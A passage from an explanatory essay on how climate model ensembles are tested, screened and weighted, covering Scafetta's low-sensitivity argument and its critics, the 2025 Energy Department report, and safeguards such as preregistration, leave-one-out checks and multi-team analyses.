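In *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*, Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009) compared warming projections with a forecast of no change and found that the projections' errors were more than seven times larger. The choice of test period largely determined this result. They applied the IPCC's projected warming of 0.03°C a year to the period from 1851 to 1975, when greenhouse gases were rising much more slowly than in the scenario behind that rate. Over 50 years, that rate would give 1.5°C of warming, far more than anyone would have expected from the emissions of the time.

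Two other forecasting researchers, Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), took a more moderate position in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*. They agreed that climate modellers had published too few formal comparisons of accuracy, but considered the usual forecasting tests insufficient because a climate model has to work at carbon dioxide levels outside the observed range. For forecasts 10 and 20 years ahead, they found that simple statistical methods were at least as accurate as a British climate model.

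Keenlyside (2011), in *Commentary on “Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change”*, welcomed the attempt but doubted the result, which changed considerably with the period and the forecast horizon. Natural fluctuations also matter much more over 20 years than over 100, so a test of short forecasts may reveal little about a projection for 2100.

### Scafetta's case for the cool models

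In *Advanced Testing of Low, Medium, and High ECS CMIP6 GCM Simulations* (2022), the physicist Nicola Scafetta used recent warming to argue that only models with a low equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) are credible. He sorted 38 model versions into three classes by ECS and compared their warming from 1980–1990 to 2011–2021 with the warming of about 0.56°C in the ERA5 reanalysis.

| Class | Model versions | Average warming between the two periods (°C) | Average warming by 2080–2100, high emissions (°C) |
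|---|---|---|---|
| Low (ECS up to 3°C) | 13 | 0.59 | 3.2 |
| Medium (3.01–4.5°C) | 11 | 0.76 | 4.1 |
| High (above 4.5°C) | 14 | 0.92 | 5.0 |

The figures are for the SSP3-7.0 scenario, and the last column is relative to 1850–1900. Scafetta concluded that every model with an ECS above 3°C overestimates the warming and that the medium and high classes are unfit for prediction. Keeping only the low class gives 3.2°C of warming by the end of the century, compared with the IPCC's assessed 3.6°C. He acknowledged that the low class might match the global figure by coincidence, because its regional pattern was wrong over most of the Earth.

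Schmidt, Jones and Kennedy (2023), in *Comment on “Advanced Testing of Low, Medium, and High ECS CMIP6 GCM”*, replied that Scafetta's paper contained numerous conceptual and statistical errors. Schmidt explained two of them in RealClimate's *The Scafetta Saga* (2023). Natural fluctuations could have raised or lowered the observed warming by about 0.1°C, so models that warmed by 0.46°C to 0.66°C are compatible with observations. Scafetta also used the average of each model's runs, which hides the effect of chance. Six runs of the American model CESM2, which has an ECS of 5.2°C, warmed by between 0.65°C and 0.86°C. The lowest is just within the compatible range, but Scafetta's table contains only the average, 0.75°C, which is outside it.

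In his *Reply to "Comment on 'Advanced Testing of Low, Medium, and High ECS'"* (2023), Scafetta argued that the critics had overstated the error in the observed average by a factor of five to ten. But his figure measures how accurately scientists know the temperature of that decade, while the critics' figure measures how far chance may have moved that decade from the underlying warming. The comparison has to allow for the critics' larger figure because the natural fluctuations in a model's run don't coincide with the real ones.

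Another problem with Scafetta's statistical test is that it becomes stricter as a class of models grows. At each place on the map, the test checks whether the class's average warming equals the observed warming. If the models' standard deviation is 0.10°C, a difference of 0.07°C is significant with 11 models, but 0.03°C is enough with 44. That makes sense if models scatter around the truth, but CMIP ensembles don't fit that assumption well.

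His table also reveals how much depends on sorting models by sensitivity instead of by their match with observations:

| Model | ECS (°C) | Class | Warming between the two periods (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorESM2-LM (Norway) | 2.5 | Low | 0.76 |
| NorESM2-MM (Norway) | 2.5 | Low | 0.67 |
| CNRM-ESM2-1 (France) | 4.8 | High | 0.62 |
| CNRM-CM6-1 (France) | 4.8 | High | 0.66 |

Scafetta rejected the two French models and kept the two Norwegian ones, although both French models are closer to the observed warming of 0.56°C. Eight of the 13 models in the low class warmed more than the observations. The limit of 3°C is also arbitrary. Raising it to 3.2°C would admit three more models and leave the class average at 0.60°C, still close to the observed value.

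Recent warming is evidence against many of the hottest models, but it doesn't justify a limit at 3°C. Schmidt supports some screening, since he co-authored Hausfather's proposal to leave out models outside the IPCC's range. He accuses Scafetta of being too attached to the conclusions he wants. Scafetta's errors don't prove that accusation, but they are errors whether or not it is true.

### The US Energy Department's report

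In July 2025, the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Its five authors, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, are well-known critics of mainstream climate assessments. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited their report when it proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public.

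The report argued that climate models are too sensitive and warm too fast, both at the surface and higher in the atmosphere. In one comparison, covering summers in the Midwest's Corn Belt from 1973 to 2022, all 36 models showed more warming than was observed.

In September 2025, more than 85 scientists led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp published a response of over 400 pages. They accused the report of selective citation, cherry-picked data and poor statistics. Hausfather objected to the report's use of a figure from the supplement to a 2019 paper of his, because the paper had found that past models predicted warming well. The report's authors had said that they focused on evidence recent assessments had played down and did not intend a comprehensive review.

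The complaint that the CMIP6 average is too warm was not new. The IPCC had already reduced the influence of the hot models in 2021, so a comparison with the unadjusted models is weak evidence about the IPCC's own projections. The Corn Belt comparison illustrates a different problem, the choice of region. If the models were right on average and the observed trend were like one more model run, it would have a 1 in 37 chance of falling below all 36 models in a given region. But someone who could choose among 50 unrelated regions would have a 75% chance of finding at least one where it did. The models may still have a real fault in the Corn Belt, where irrigation and dense crops cool the summers, but that would be little evidence about the global warming they project.

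Environmental organisations sued, after which the department disbanded the group in September 2025. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees when it set up the group. The EPA repealed its finding in February 2026 on legal grounds, not on the basis of the report. Neither decision settled the scientific argument about the models.

### Using the same observations three times

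A subtler influence on the result begins before anyone combines the models. If modellers tune their models to a set of observations, and researchers then use the same set to evaluate and weight them, those observations affect the result three times but provide no more information than if they had been used once.

Katzenberger and colleagues point out that the problem is worse with reanalyses, because scientists use weather or climate models to produce them. Some inputs also make models look better than they are. In many historical simulations, modellers enter observed carbon dioxide levels directly, so a good match with past temperatures doesn't mean the model's carbon cycle is realistic.

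In the invented ensemble, the team behind model F could change its aerosol settings so that its past trend falls from 0.30°C to 0.20°C per decade while its projection stays at 4.4°C. F's share of the performance-weighted average would then rise from 0.3% to 25%, and the average would rise from 2.7°C to 3.1°C, even though the analyst followed the same rule. The formula would give F the same weight whether better physics or better tuning had improved its past trend.

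### Pressure to match the accepted sensitivity

Modelling centres know which climate sensitivities other scientists consider plausible. Katzenberger and colleagues describe an implicit incentive to submit a centre's less extreme simulations.

Fildes and Kourentzes mention the related practice of omitting results that seem absurd, such as a new ice age. Green and Armstrong regard rejecting runs that show cooling as a sign of bias. But in one large experiment they cite, the cooling came from a simplified ocean without currents, so the researchers had a physical reason to exclude those runs. It is harder to know whether anyone would have looked for a fault if the same ocean had produced 3°C of warming.

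CMIP6 is good evidence that the pressure has limits. Many centres submitted models with sensitivities well above the accepted range, though they must have known these would attract criticism. If later generations of models cluster closely around 3°C, it will be hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from better cloud physics and how much from wanting to avoid that criticism.

### Do value judgements belong in these choices?

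Philosophers call the chance that a scientist wrongly accepts or rejects a hypothesis "inductive risk". In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that this risk makes value judgements unavoidable, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.

For example, suppose the evidence gives a 20% chance that a hot model's high warming is realistic. When designing a dam, wrongly excluding the model might do nine times as much harm as wrongly keeping it, so an analyst should keep it if that chance is above 10%, which it is. For a study of average river flow, both mistakes might be equally bad. The threshold would then be 50%, and the same evidence would support dropping the model.

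Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. The philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that this solves the problem for climate models, because modellers' past decisions about which processes to prioritise also affect the probabilities, and nobody can fully trace these effects. Wendy Parker answers that many of these decisions have practical causes, such as limited computing time, and that scientists can report coarser ranges when they lack the evidence for precise probabilities.

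Manski reports that many philosophers now accept that values play some part in science, but he also draws on economics, where researchers try to keep the two separate. In this approach, society decides what matters, and scientists report what each policy would do under every credible model. This leaves less room for hidden values, though they can still influence which models scientists treat as credible.

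The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but should never count as evidence themselves. An analyst may keep a hot model because a dam failure would be terrible, but should not conclude for that reason that high warming is likely. Nor should the analyst conclude that high warming is unlikely because climate policy is expensive.

### Fixing the rules in advance

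The most direct protection is to publish the rule before seeing how it affects the projection. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large US trials of heart disease treatments. Before 2000, when researchers didn't have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. Afterwards, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but its size suggests that freedom to choose the outcome had mattered.

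Climate researchers can't fully copy this with CMIP6, because they already know its results. They have a better chance with CMIP7 while most of its projections are not yet available. A team that published its weighting formula, observations and limits now could not have chosen them for their effect on the new average. The test would not be completely blind, because many of the new models succeed models whose sensitivity is known.

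A fixed rule can still be bad, like the COVID-19 hub's weights for case numbers. Researchers may improve such a rule later, as the hub did when it capped the weights, as long as readers can tell which version came first.

### Showing every model

Katzenberger and colleagues say it is essential to report how all the available models perform before ranking or weighting any of them, and to state the selection criteria openly. In the Scafetta dispute, for example, Scafetta published a table of every model, so any reader can see that some of the models he rejected matched the observations better than some he kept. But the table gave only one number per model, and his critics needed the public archive to find the differences between runs. It is therefore better to publish every run.

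Small choices, such as which grid to use, are easier to overlook. Researchers have to convert model output to a common grid before they can combine models with different grids, and a coarser grid smooths out local extremes. Katzenberger and colleagues found that many studies don't report which grid they used or why.

Openness also works slowly. Schmidt, Jones and Kennedy wrote their criticism within days, but the journal took about 17 months to publish it, partly because its editors waited for Scafetta's reply. According to Scafetta's *Comment and Reply to GRL on evaluation of CMIP6 simulations* (2023), the journal rejected a request to retract the paper and chose to publish an exchange instead. Until the criticism appeared, the journal gave readers of the original paper no notice that anyone disputed it.

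### Leaving one model out at a time

A leave-one-out check recalculates the result with each model removed in turn. If removing one model changes the answer a lot, the result depends too heavily on that model. The check can also show how much a mistake about one model matters. RealClimate (2022) noted that Scafetta had placed the South Korean model KACE in the medium class, when its correct ECS of 4.75°C puts it in the high class. The error hardly mattered, because moving KACE lowers the medium class's average warming only from 0.76°C to 0.75°C.

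Removing one model at a time can be falsely reassuring when models are related. In the invented ensemble, removing any single model leaves the plain average between 2.8°C and 3.3°C, but removing E and F together lowers it to 2.6°C. Researchers should therefore also remove whole families of related models.

Removing one model at a time also fails to reveal faults in the observations. With performance weights, the result stays between 2.6°C and 2.8°C whichever model is removed, but an observed trend of 0.22°C per decade instead of 0.19°C would raise the weighted average to 3.0°C. A thorough check also leaves out or replaces each set of observations.

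### Comparing rules and teams

Analysts can make selective reporting harder by publishing the results of several rules side by side. Katzenberger and colleagues describe a study of polar warming that gave results with and without outliers, and another study in which excluding outliers made little difference. Readers needn't worry much about which rule the analyst preferred if reasonable rules agree, but any spread between their results is part of the uncertainty.

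But the list of rules can itself be selective. Someone who wants a low figure could add three slightly different screens against hot models and present their agreement as confirmation. Rules that use the same observed trend also tend to be wrong together.

Separate teams are a stronger check because they make different choices without being asked to. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same football data and asked them whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Someone who read only one of the analyses could not have known how much the answer depended on the team.

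Climate scientists could do the same by giving several teams the same projections and question, and having them commit to their methods before comparing answers. This would show how individual choices affect the result, but would not reveal errors that everyone shares. Green and Armstrong's nearly identical audit scores illustrate this limit, since two raters who have worked on the same checklist can agree because they think alike.

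### Guidelines and shared tools

The guidelines Katzenberger and colleagues published in 2026, with CMIP7 in mind, are advisory. They include a procedure for deciding how many simulations a study needs. Researchers define their question, an error measure and the largest error they would accept. They then draw random subsets of different sizes and find the smallest size that meets the limit. That size is reliable only if it is less than half the full set, because larger subsets contain so much of the full set that they are bound to resemble it. The procedure prevents an analyst from stopping at a convenient number, but it doesn't determine which models to use.

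Shared evaluation software such as ESMValTool calculates the same comparisons with observations for every model, so others can repeat them exactly. For CMIP7, the Rapid Evaluation Framework combines several of these packages and is meant to test new simulations soon after centres submit them. An analyst who uses a different test will then have to explain why the standard ones weren't suitable.

A standard test gives modelling centres a target, and Katzenberger and colleagues warn that common benchmarks could make models more alike. CMIP's tools make the evidence easier to compare, but they don't rank or weight the models.

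### Why judgement remains

Katzenberger and colleagues doubt that universal rules for combining models are possible, because the right compromise depends on the question. Reducing the influence of outliers is safe when studying average temperature, but outliers may matter most when studying rare disasters, so someone has to decide which kind of study it is.

Every safeguard still leaves someone with a similar decision. Someone has to write the rule that is fixed in advance, decide what counts as a model in a table of all models, and choose the question that separate teams will answer. Drawing four of the six invented models at random would stop anyone from picking favourites, but someone would still have to choose the six, and chance alone would typically shift the average by 0.25°C.
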